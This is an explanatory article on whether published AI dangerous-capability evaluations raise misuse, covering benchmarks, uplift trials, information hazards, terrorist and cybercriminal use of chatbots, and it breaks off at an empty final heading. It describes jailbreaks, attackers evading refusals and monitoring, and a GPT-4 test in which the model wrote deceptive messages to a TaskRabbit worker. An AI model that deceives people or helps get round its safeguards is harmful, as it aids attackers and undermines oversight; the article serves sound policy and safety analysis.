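# Whether public checks of AI dangerous capabilities increase misuse

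## What public checks of dangerous AI capabilities are

A public check is a test of an AI model's dangerous capabilities, or of the safeguards meant to prevent their use, that has published results or that outsiders can order themselves. Dangerous capabilities are those that could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into a hospital's network or making a biological weapon. The companies that build large AI models test for these capabilities, as do government institutes and independent laboratories, and many of them publish what they find. Buyers, governments and defenders learn from public checks where the danger lies, but attackers may too, so it is an open question whether publication makes misuse more or less likely.

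### What the tests measure

Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, reserves the term "dangerous capability" for a skill that weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can give that kind of help. The tester has to specify who the attacker is, because the same model may matter a great deal to one attacker and hardly at all to another. A state laboratory, for example, already has most of what it needs, while a novice has almost nothing. The tester also has to specify what the model does not provide, such as the laboratory needed to follow its advice.

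The cheapest method is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of difficult virology questions that include images. Human experts average 0.221, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a score of 0.58 for Mythos. Other benchmarks give the model tasks to carry out. ExploitBench supplies 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and the score depends on how far the model gets towards taking over the program. Anthropic counted 222 complete takeovers in 410 runs.

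Benchmarks are quick to run and easy to repeat, but a score measures the model by itself, not what a person could do with it, as Vaccaro, Song and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026). Scores can also overstate a model's abilities. GPT-6 Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspects in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that this figure is too high, because the benchmark uses old flaws that the model may have seen in training. Astra still did much better than its predecessor on a private version that OpenAI built from flaws disclosed after the training data ended.

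In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get harmful help from the model and then judge what they got. Anthropic's panel used a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2. Two of the chemists rated the model as equal to a knowledgeable expert and a third gave it 0, so the score evidently depends a good deal on the rater. Vaccaro and colleagues object that red-teamers usually stop once harmful text appears and rarely check what the same person could have done with a search engine.

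An uplift trial supplies the missing comparison. Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to do something harmful, compared with the tools they already had. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that some participants work with ordinary tools such as web search and others with the model, and that the model also attempt the task alone, to show whether the people who used it contributed anything. Their measure is a ratio:

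U = performance of people with the model ÷ performance of people without it

A U of 1 means no uplift, and a U of 5 means a fivefold gain. If unaided people score zero, the ratio has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that result as alarming in itself, because the model has let people do something they could not do at all without it. Nobody runs these trials on real weapons. Participants work on safer stand-in tasks, and it remains unclear how well these predict what people could do with a real weapon.

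Two trials in the CSIS guide show how much results can depend on the task. Compared with people who had only the internet, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol. In a 153-person trial in a working laboratory, however, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work. How much 4.7 times the odds raises the success rate depends on how many people succeed unaided. If one in ten did, the rate would rise to about 34%, a U of 3.4, but if half did, it would rise to 82%, a U of only 1.6. The laboratory result does not establish that the models tested had no effect, still less that models released since have none. Large trials can take months, and Anthropic may omit them for models that do not advance the frontier.

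### Capability results and safeguard results

A safeguard is a measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, and many add a classifier, a separate program that screens conversations and blocks some of them. A jailbreak is an input that gets harmful help from the model despite its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on most requests in a field. Testers need a version without safeguards, which developers call "helpful-only" or "railfree", to learn what the model can do, and the version with safeguards to learn how well they work.

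SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers both the model's capabilities and its safeguards. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, first tested the model with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. It beat every model SecureBio had tested before on three of four knowledge benchmarks. SecureBio tested the safeguards separately after a limited release. The model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%, and it answered 99% of the safe prompts correctly. The 66% figure doesn't measure how useful the remaining answers were, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol would do a third of the work on a weapon. It also doesn't measure resistance to jailbreaks, which SecureBio had said in an earlier report on OpenAI models that it did not systematically assess.

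Developers used to publish one kind of result without the other. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found that few reported both, and they set out four combinations of results to show what each would justify. A model with little dangerous capability may be safe to release even if it refuses badly. A model with dangerous capability and reliable refusals may be safe to offer as an online service, though not to give away. The same grid looks rather different from the attacker's side:

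| | Safeguards held in the test | Safeguards failed in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Little dangerous capability | The model is not worth the effort. | The model will answer, but the answers add little to a web search. |
| Dangerous capability | The model would be useful to anyone who found a jailbreak or stole a copy. | The model is useful, and a way past its safeguards exists. |

An attacker learns from a capability result whether a model is worth trying to misuse, and from a safeguard result how hard its safeguards are to bypass. Even if a report shows that a model has dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, an attacker who knows only the failure rate still has to find or obtain a jailbreak.

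A safeguard result also depends on which safeguards the tester left on. OpenAI runs the jailbreak tests in its system card on the model without the classifiers that protect the public product, so the rates describe one of several layers of protection. Repeated attempts also make a safeguard more likely to fail. If a safeguard stopped each independent attempt 99% of the time, it would have about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of stopping 100 in a row. For attackers who adapt as they go, OpenAI therefore reports how often the model holds through a whole series of attempts. Because no tester can try every jailbreak, Bowen and colleagues treat the harm that testers get out of a safeguarded model as a lower bound on what an attacker could get.

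### Hosted and open-weight models

The strongest models are mostly hosted, meaning that the developer keeps the model on its own servers and users send requests to it. The developer can change the safeguards after release, close an account or withdraw the model. Being able to repair the safeguards does not prove that a repair has worked. When a flaw was found in the safeguards of GPT-5.5, OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, could not properly run the tests that would have verified the final version.

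An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. Once people have downloaded copies, the maker cannot recall them, enforce their safeguards, or fix a published flaw in them. Users can also train the model to stop refusing requests, so the capability result is nearly all that matters to an attacker.

The capabilities that only hosted models have change over time. *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, from The Decoder, describes AISI tests in which open-weight models trailed the leading hosted ones by about seven months on a simulated 32-step network attack. A test of a given length cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI has cautioned that the gaps it measured up to February 2026 do not predict whether open-weight models will match the larger jumps that hosted models made afterwards. But if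 a similar lag persists, a capability found in a hosted model can be expected in a downloadable one within a year or so, and users will be able to remove any safeguards they do not want.

### The forms a public check takes

The most familiar form is the developer's own model report, or system card, published with the model. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, dated September 3, 2026, covers both jailbreaks and capabilities. Such reports vary in how much they disclose. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares several against a checklist of good reporting. OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology benchmark and 8 of 22 for another, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro report met at most 5 of 19 for any benchmark.

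Outside testers also publish reports, such as SecureBio's on GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's December 2026 report on the same model covers a test on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI had spent five months building the network. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would get through. GPT-6.2 Astra, tested without the public version's guardrails against cyberattacks, got through in all 12 runs. An error in the set-up, however, gave the model more access at the start than AISI had intended, as Mathur describes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

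An outside evaluator's report can also qualify a developer's claims. OpenAI judges that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the security firm Irregular also reported a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

A ranking compares many models on one scale. ExploitBench has a public leaderboard for capability, and the testing organisations FAR.AI and Gray Swan publish rankings of safeguards. A downloadable test is more open than a ranking, because anyone with a model can run it. SEC-bench Pro is a benchmark with public grading code, and the version OpenAI used contains 183 flaws in browser software. OpenAI ran the grading code, found that it graded some answers incorrectly, and reported an improvement to the maintainer.

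When a tester runs a test on request, it keeps the questions private. SecureBio, for example, runs private evaluations for developers and other interested parties. It gives developers summary statistics but not the solutions, and it reserves the right to decline requests if protections against harmful use of its testing are inadequate.

The results of all of these can be published in more or less detail. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI asked two experts in pandemic science to test whether open-ended prompts would elicit sensitive ideas about biological threats from a version without guardrails. It published their overall verdict that the model was weak at this, but withheld the specific findings. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reason, which was that those findings might draw attention to harmful insights. An information hazard is a risk of harm from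 spreading true information. OpenAI's worry resembles one kind, called an attention hazard, in which publicity points an attacker to an option that was already knowable.

### What would count as more misuse

A high score in a test is not yet misuse. AISI made the point about its own result: in the remarks that Mathur quotes, it noted that a real attacker would face safeguards and monitoring, would still have to get into the network, and would have to avoid or outpace the people defending it. Misuse is an outcome in the world, and it has three parts, namely how many attempts people make to do harm with a model, how many of these succeed, and how severe the successes are. As a rough formula:

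expected harm = attempts × share of attempts that succeed × average harm per success

Publication may push these quantities in opposite directions. Suppose a published safeguard failure doubles the number of attempts, but also pressures the developer into improving the safeguard, which halves the share of attempts that succeed. The number of successes stays the same. But if the attackers who still succeed are the more skilled ones, the average harm per success may rise, and total harm with it. Counting only attempts or only successes would therefore be misleading.

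The question is whether expected harm is higher or lower than it would have been without the publication, with the same model on sale and the same attackers trying to use it. Comparing the months before and after publication can't answer this. Anthropic, for example, publishes a system card alongside each new model, so the model alone might explain a rise in attacks that month. Without the card, some attackers would have tried the model themselves or read about it elsewhere, and whatever they would have known anyway (their counterfactual possession of the information) does not count against the publication.

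## Tracing how a published result could change misuse

A published test result can change the amount of misuse only if somebody learns of it and acts differently. An attacker might try something new, switch to a better model or give up. A defender might repair a safeguard or pay for research. Each response needs separate analysis because a single report can make one more likely and another less likely.

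### What attackers could learn

*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), sorts harmful information partly by the form it takes, and its typology covers most of the attackers' routes. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a bomb, and an idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable reader can work out the details from. An attention hazard arises because an attacker has countless ways of doing harm to choose from and publicity shortens the search. OpenAI's worry resembled this last kind.

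At the simplest, an attacker could learn from a test that an option exists. Evaluators can hardly avoid some risk of this, since they choose what to test by asking what would be most dangerous. Bostrom says that defenders' conclusions are more useful to an adversary when the defenders focus better on their greatest vulnerabilities.

An attacker who knows of an option may still doubt that it would work. Bostrom considers the mere demonstration that something is possible to be valuable information, and gives the nuclear bomb as an example. Even without instructions, AISI's result with GPT-6.2 Astra gave people less reason to doubt that a model could get through a simulated company network.

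Test results can also help an attacker choose a tool. SecureBio reported that GPT-5.6 Sol refused fewer high-risk prompts than the best models do. Attackers could probably find that out themselves in an afternoon, so the report helps them little. Scores awarded by experts may help more, because a novice cannot judge whether a model's advice about a failed virology experiment is right, and a published score supplies some of that judgement.

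Prompts, transcripts and answer keys can teach a method directly. Publishers have the most control over this data hazard, because they can leave such material out and still report the score. But Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable. OpenAI's statement that it had withheld its experts' findings on GPT-6.2 Astra could have prompted that inference, even though it was published with a reassuring verdict.

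Bostrom's other categories apply less closely to technical reports. A template hazard comes from an example that people imitate, and a signalling hazard comes from what an act reveals about the person who performs it. An evocation hazard comes from a vivid description that triggers impulses a dry one would not, which is more of a concern for press coverage than for a table of scores.

Bostrom set out to catalogue harms, so his typology has no place for a result that deters attackers. A report might deter them by showing that a model gives novices bad advice or that the developer monitors accounts for misuse. But an attacker who fears monitoring can switch from a hosted model to an open-weight one running on a private machine. The developer would then see less misuse of its own model, whether or not total misuse had fallen.

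### What defenders could do

Developers can respond to a bad result by fixing their safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all added precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background make biological weapons. High scores on virology tests influenced such decisions, according to the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Publishing the scores may not have, because developers run many of these tests themselves and get others privately from SecureBio, so they would have known the results anyway.

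Publication matters more to defenders who get no private results. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their customers and orders, legislators can regulate, and governments and charities can fund research. All three have been happening. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, the United States imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA in 2026. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes the United Kingdom's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which has £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The coverage does not trace either measure to a published evaluation, and a government with its own testing institute also has private results to act on.

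A *New York Times* report of April 2026 involved several of these routes. Scientists who test chatbots for AI companies had shared more than a dozen conversations in which models, including some already open to the public, gave detailed help with biological attacks. One of them, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, asked the newspaper not to name the pathogen in his test or give other details, for fear of inspiring an attack, according to La Nación's *Bots de IA le explicaron a científicos cómo fabricar armas biológicas*. His request dealt with the data hazard, but the idea that chatbots can help plan an attack still reached every reader in a fairly vivid form.

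SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that the company whose model Relman tested later added safeguards, which he considered insufficient. He had tested the model the previous summer, before its release, so the company's response did not depend on the article. The article may have pressured other companies or governments, but the coverage mentions no such effect. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the models' answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm.

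### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The companies' reply raises the question of how much a publication adds to what people already have. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) includes this question in a general framework for judging whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote it after a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first declined to release in full because people might use it to mass-produce fake text. Both sides had borrowed their arguments from computer security, and Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that those arguments applied to AI.

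The framework has two factors for attackers. The first is counterfactual possession, which is whether they would get the knowledge without the publication, either by discovering it themselves or from other attackers. The second is their capacity to absorb and apply what is published. They have to find the publication and understand it, and they may also need money, equipment and skills that it does not supply. Some defensive knowledge is easy to use for attacks. For example, the design of a detector can show how to evade it.

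The same two factors apply to defenders, who gain nothing from a warning about a danger they already knew of. Defenders also need a remedy, so Shevlane and Dafoe ask how many more people will look for one after publication, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it would be to spread. Whether an effective remedy exists can depend on whether the flaw is superficial or lies in the fundamentals of the system. A remedy is easier to spread if a single company can impose it centrally than if millions of people must each change their locks.

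The attackers who gain most from a publication are those who can use the knowledge but could not have found it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone" of capability. Their reasoning can be put as a formula:

gain from publication = chance of being able to apply it × (1 − chance of having it anyway)

Suppose a novice has a 5% chance of being able to apply a result and no chance of finding it alone. Publication then raises the novice's chance of being able to use it by 5 percentage points. A state laboratory can certainly apply the result but has a 95% chance of having it already, so its chance also rises by 5 points. A biology graduate with a 50% chance of being able to apply the result and a 20% chance of having it anyway gains 40 points, eight times as much as either. These figures are invented, but they show why considering only novices or only states can mislead.

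Which attackers a publication could help depends on what it contains. Ready-made code can help even people with little skill, while an insight that only a handful of scientists could have reached can help even very capable attackers. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that the benefit of using an AI model also depends on skill. People with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, a report of a model's abilities would also be most useful to them.

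It is harder than it looks to establish whether an attacker would have had information without the published result, because public availability shows only that they could have had it. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio responds to early sceptics who thought chatbots could add nothing to what a search engine already offered. He says that getting everything synthesised in reply to one question is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing. Bostrom makes much the same point about publications, arguing that further discussion of a public idea can still make it more salient.

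Shevlane and Dafoe give no weight to the argument that somebody else would soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask what they would want the whole field to do. If ten laboratories each publish because the other nine will, all ten reports come out, even though each laboratory is right that its own report made no difference.

Developers reason in a similar way about releasing models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether the company's Beam model gave a novice more help than Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in writing a plan for a biological weapon. The trial included no laboratory work, and its results were not statistically significant. Even in a larger trial, comparing each model with the previous one would not limit how much help models eventually give. If developers accepted a 20% increase in help from each of five successive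 models, the fifth would give about 2.5 times as much help as the original model (1.2^5).

### Testing the comparison with software

Software flaws are fairly well suited to publication under this framework. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves. In other fields, publication can help defenders less. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system. Some viruses have no vaccine, and learning how to enrich uranium does not make a country better protected from a nuclear bomb.

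Shevlane and Dafoe placed AI closer to these harder cases because AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals had used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, which worked because people recognise one another by voice. Nobody can patch that habit, and few people would want to give it up. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would, on balance, make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would.

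That conclusion concerned research that anyone could rebuild and use. A jailbreak in a hosted model is a flaw in one company's product, and Shevlane and Dafoe count such central control over repairs in favour of publication. Whether their pessimism applies to a public check therefore depends on what the check found and in which kind of model:

| Published result | What defenders would have to change | Who could change it |
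|---|---|---|
| Safeguard failure, hosted model | The model's training or filters | The developer, for all users at once |
| Safeguard failure, open-weight model | Copies that people have already downloaded | Nobody |
| Dangerous capability, hosted model | Access to the model, or the targets it could help attack | The developer for access, many separate organisations for the targets |
| Dangerous capability, open-weight model | The targets | Many separate organisations |

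Only the top row resembles a software flaw, and only imperfectly, because a developer can't impose a fix that doesn't exist yet. When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with its content filters off, some refusals still contained part of the answer, and innocent-sounding requests could weaken others. A single patch seems unlikely to solve this, since a developer might block the published example and leave the underlying weakness in place.

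Capability results have one defensive advantage that the table leaves out. As long as open-weight models lag behind hosted ones, a published result about a hosted model gives hospitals and software companies advance warning, though this helps only if they can act on it in time.

### Hazards of evaluation and the case for sharing

Shevlane later took up evaluations directly, with a larger group. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, describe four hazards of conducting and reporting them:

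- **Spreading dangerous capabilities.** Results could spur investment in new weapons programmes. Other people could train models on the test questions, or reuse the techniques that drew out a dangerous ability. A model that researchers have deliberately trained to be dangerous is a hazard in itself.
- **Competitive pressure.** A developer that learns it has fallen behind may rush its next release and spend less time on safety.
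- **Superficial safety.** Developers may train models to pass a well-known test, by accident or to deceive auditors, without making them safer in general.
- **Harm during the test.** In one evaluation of GPT-4, for instance, testers sent deceptive messages that the model had written to a real worker on the website TaskRabbit.

Competitive pressure and superficial safety could increase misuse even if no attacker read a report, because both leave models with weaker safeguards on the market. People could use published test questions to train a dangerous model or to make a model look safe, so Shevlane and colleagues suggest keeping some tests private. They still recommend that developers consider reporting results outside the company, including to scientists and policymakers, but suggest that reports between competitors before a release state only that a model has passed certain high thresholds.

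Paul Christiano, one of their co-authors, argued for more openness in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He maintains that developers who underestimate their models will take too few precautions, and that evidence of dangerous capabilities is a major reason governments act. Many people are already pushing AI forward as fast as they can, so he expects further information to speed them up only a little. He thinks clear evidence would affect policy more. His "wild guess" is that the benefits of sharing are five to ten times as large as the harm from faster AI progress.

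That ratio cannot settle the question of misuse. Christiano was mainly concerned with the risk that AI systems take over, and the downside he weighed was acceleration, not help to attackers. His argument about government action applies reasonably well to misuse, since legislators need evidence of those risks too. He also argues that published results are most informative to people outside the field, because those who work with models already have a good sense of what they can do. That may count against publishing when the concern is misuse, since most would-be attackers, like legislators, are outside the field.

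### Al-Qaeda and the warnings of its enemies

The best-known evidence of an attention hazard is a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda sent to Muhammad Atif, the head of its military committee, on April 15, 1999. Alan Cullison of the *Wall Street Journal* recovered it from a computer he had bought in Kabul, and René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote it in their history of al-Qaeda's biological weapons programme for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. Zawahiri wrote that, despite the extreme danger of these weapons, al-Qaeda had noticed them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them". Its enemies, he explained, kept saying how worried they were that anyone could make such weapons simply, from materials that were easy to get. By his account, then, the warnings both brought the weapons to al-Qaeda's attention and made them seem feasible. He and Atif started a programme the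 following month.

Zawahiri's message was private and written to a colleague, which makes it better evidence of motive than a public boast. It shows that at least one group of attackers paid attention to what its enemies feared, and that one of its leaders said this was how he became interested. He may still have simplified the history, because he was arguing for the weapons and the enemy's fear of them helped his case.

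Other evidence points to earlier or different causes. Al-Qaeda's structure, which dates from the early 1990s, included a committee for weapons of mass destruction, and Osama bin Laden declared in 1998 that acquiring such weapons was a religious duty. Former CIA director George Tenet traced the group's interest to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. The warning Zawahiri had in mind may have come from US defence secretary William Cohen, who held up a bag of sugar on television in November 1997 to illustrate the threat from anthrax, but this link is conjecture.

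The programme failed. It had a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, its first scientist could not obtain a dangerous strain, and al-Qaeda abandoned the laboratory after the American-led invasion of Afghanistan in October 2001. If the warnings did cause the programme, they led to one failed attempt. That doesn't show that such warnings are harmless, since a success could have killed a great many people. One message is also too little evidence to judge how often warnings attract attackers or whether these warnings did more harm than good, because it doesn't cover groups that heard them and ignored them, or precautions that governments took because of them.

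A politician saying that a weapon is easy to make is also quite different from a laboratory publishing a model's test score. Zawahiri read technical literature and sent Atif a list of books and articles to obtain, but he thought that finding a specialist would be fastest, safest and cheapest. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, he had the publications but lacked the capacity to apply them. A report that a chatbot can do part of a specialist's work would be directly relevant to that problem, though Zawahiri's case doesn't show what attackers read today.

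### A high score and a failed experiment

Two findings from 2026 would give such a reader opposite impressions. One comes from SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Its 322 questions cover practical laboratory problems and draw on tacit knowledge that textbooks tend to omit, but they exclude overtly hazardous material. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to a post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. Its writer was one of the researchers behind the Active Site trial, discussed below. In April 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. An attacker could conclude that a chatbot now gives better advice than a virologist.

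The other finding comes from the 153-person laboratory trial in the CSIS guide, run by the nonprofit Active Site. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that together model the production of a virus. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of the time, with safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). An untrained attacker who read this result could conclude that a chatbot would not help.

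The trial is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems. Experts and forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to succeed, but so few participants did that one or two lucky ones could swing the result, as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains. If the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The confidence interval for the model group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

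The more detailed results lean towards a modest benefit. The model group did better on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and 68.8% of its members succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the internet group. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the fact and estimated that models multiply the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants were given the materials and a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to arrange.

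The two findings are compatible because virologists wrote the test's questions, while novices had to think of their own. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% when the work stayed on a computer. However, novices with and without models scored about the same on a long virology exercise in which both groups received the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues think that having the paper removed the need to search the literature, which would make this a small case of counterfactual possession.

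According to the Hindustan Times, novices who used models scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, whereas the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%. The comparison may mix models of different ages, but it suggests that people fail to extract much of a model's knowledge. People with some training would presumably extract more. The Active Site trial can't confirm this, since 84% of its participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of biology experience. If it is true, the two publications together could discourage the people least able to do harm while encouraging those in the Goldilocks zone.

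They also differ in how long they remain informative. After better models appear, a high score is still a fair guide to what AI can do, but a finding of no significant uplift goes out of date. According to Homeland Security News Wire, SecureBio and RAND, a research organisation, later analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate. A DNA supplier that relaxed its checks because of the trial would be relying on the weaknesses of older models that attackers no longer need to use.

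## Looking for misuse that followed publication

Zawahiri said that his enemies' warnings had drawn his attention to biological weapons, but he wrote more than twenty years before ChatGPT existed. More recent evidence comes from interviews with former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, a study of cybercrime forums, and Anthropic's records of how people misused its Claude models. None of this work was meant to find out whether attackers read published evaluations, but it shows how attackers hear about models, who teaches them, and what they do when a model refuses. This gives some idea of where a published result could have made a difference.

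### What former members of Boko Haram recalled

In July 2026 Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, based on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of an ISIS-backed terror group in northeast Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that the interviewees named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek among the group's tools. They said AI had helped the group identify captured equipment, plan attacks, build more powerful bombs and work out afterwards what had gone wrong.

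By their account, the group learned to use AI from other jihadists. Former members of one faction, Islamic State West Africa Province, said foreign operatives came to its camps between 2023 and 2025. About 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters attended one session. The trainers provided laptops, taught commanders to write prompts and jailbreak the models, and gave more help later. A former militant quoted in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* remembered a projector and a big screen. The rival faction got its training through different contacts. Both factions then set up dedicated AI teams, each with five to 20 people according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Ordinary fighters generally had to send their questions to these teams.

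If a published evaluation contributed to this, it probably did so through the trainers. They may have read that one model refuses less often than another and built their lessons around it. Juelich interviewed the students, who would have had no reason to know this.

Coverage of the study describes what members did when a model refused, but not how they chose between models. Selected members had learned to work around refusals, asked the trainers for help when they got stuck, and changed accounts if a provider blocked one. The AI teams also managed paid subscriptions on several platforms. People with that many chatbots can find out which one will answer by asking each the same question, so a published comparison would have saved them some time but given them little information they couldn't find themselves.

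The group also did not need technical reports to get ideas. A commander whose fighters kept dying in the trenches around military bases got an idea from a film in which a motorcycle jumped a bridge. He asked a chatbot how to do something similar, and it gave him a method. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that 18 fighters died in training and eight made the jump.

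The interviewees had left the group and may have misremembered or exaggerated. Dexter Ingram, a former State Department counterterrorism official, stresses in *The Handler Was the App* that this is field testimony, not server logs, and adds that nothing proves the fighters became measurably more lethal. Juelich does not claim that AI enabled any attack that would otherwise have been impossible. For public checks, the relevant memory is how people first heard that a certain chatbot was easy to misuse, and they are likely to remember that less well than a training session.

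The dates of Juelich's fieldwork are also uncertain. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), for which she gave an interview, puts the fieldwork in 2025 and 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) puts it in 2023 and 2024, with some interviews in 2025. If the earlier dates are right, the study can't show how the group reacted to any evaluation published in 2026. Any reaction would matter because some former members said the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons, although its use of AI remained conventional.

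### What cybercriminals talk about

Cybercriminals leave a much larger written record. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They kept 97,895 threads that mentioned AI and began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 10, 2025. They used software to sort the threads into topics and analysed about 3,200 closely. One researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions. The team later extended the set of threads to July 10, 2026, bringing the total to 175,290.

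Researchers found much interest in AI but little change in hacking. People who could already program saved time, while beginners got less help from chatbots than from the ready-made scripts that forum members have long shared. AI made more difference to spam websites, social media bots and romance fraud, which were already highly automated.

Forum members did follow the news, and when they discussed deepfakes in fraud or attacks on companies' chatbots, they were mostly repeating stories from the cybersecurity press. The closest thing to an attention hazard involved "Dark AI", chatbots that their sellers advertised as having no safeguards. The press covered products such as WormGPT heavily, security companies publicised the threat in their marketing, and many forum members asked for free access. But Hughes and colleagues saw no significant evidence that beginners succeeded in learning from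 these tools or building anything with them. The apparent developers of one product withdrew it and complained about the coverage, saying that anyone could get the same results from a jailbroken ChatGPT.

Publicity may have raised the number of attempts in this case while the share that succeeded stayed low. But the sellers were advertising on the same forums and could have created the interest themselves. The publicity was also about criminal products, and a government institute's report on a mainstream model might attract different readers or be more widely believed.

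Members relied on one another for practical advice. Many reported that DeepSeek had lighter safeguards than American models, which amounts to an informal public check by the attackers. They also traded jailbreaks, but by late 2024 those for the main hosted models were hard to find and usually stopped working within days or a week. Members turned to jailbreaks for open-weight models, whose safeguards nobody repairs, and accepted weaker and slower answers. Information about a specific safeguard failure therefore seems to lose its value to attackers quickly if the model is hosted, but not if it is downloadable.

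Hughes and colleagues doubt that laboratory demonstrations are a good guide to what criminals will do. Their example is Rowhammer, a highly complex attack on computer memory that researchers have shown to work but criminals hardly ever use. An attack that experienced researchers can carry out in a well-equipped laboratory may be too difficult for a forum member, or more expensive than an old script that does the job. In that case, criminals may seldom copy a published demonstration, even if it is widely read.

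The study covers forums that are open to anyone, so it provides little evidence about closed groups or governments. Some communities may also have moved to Discord or Telegram, and somebody who found a profitable use for AI might keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues answer that a real advance would normally create a market for tools and services, which they would have expected to see. This is reasonable for tools, but it doesn't work for published test results. Nobody can sell results that anyone can read for free, and a criminal who chose a model after reading a system card wouldn't create a market for researchers to find.

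### What Anthropic saw on its own platform

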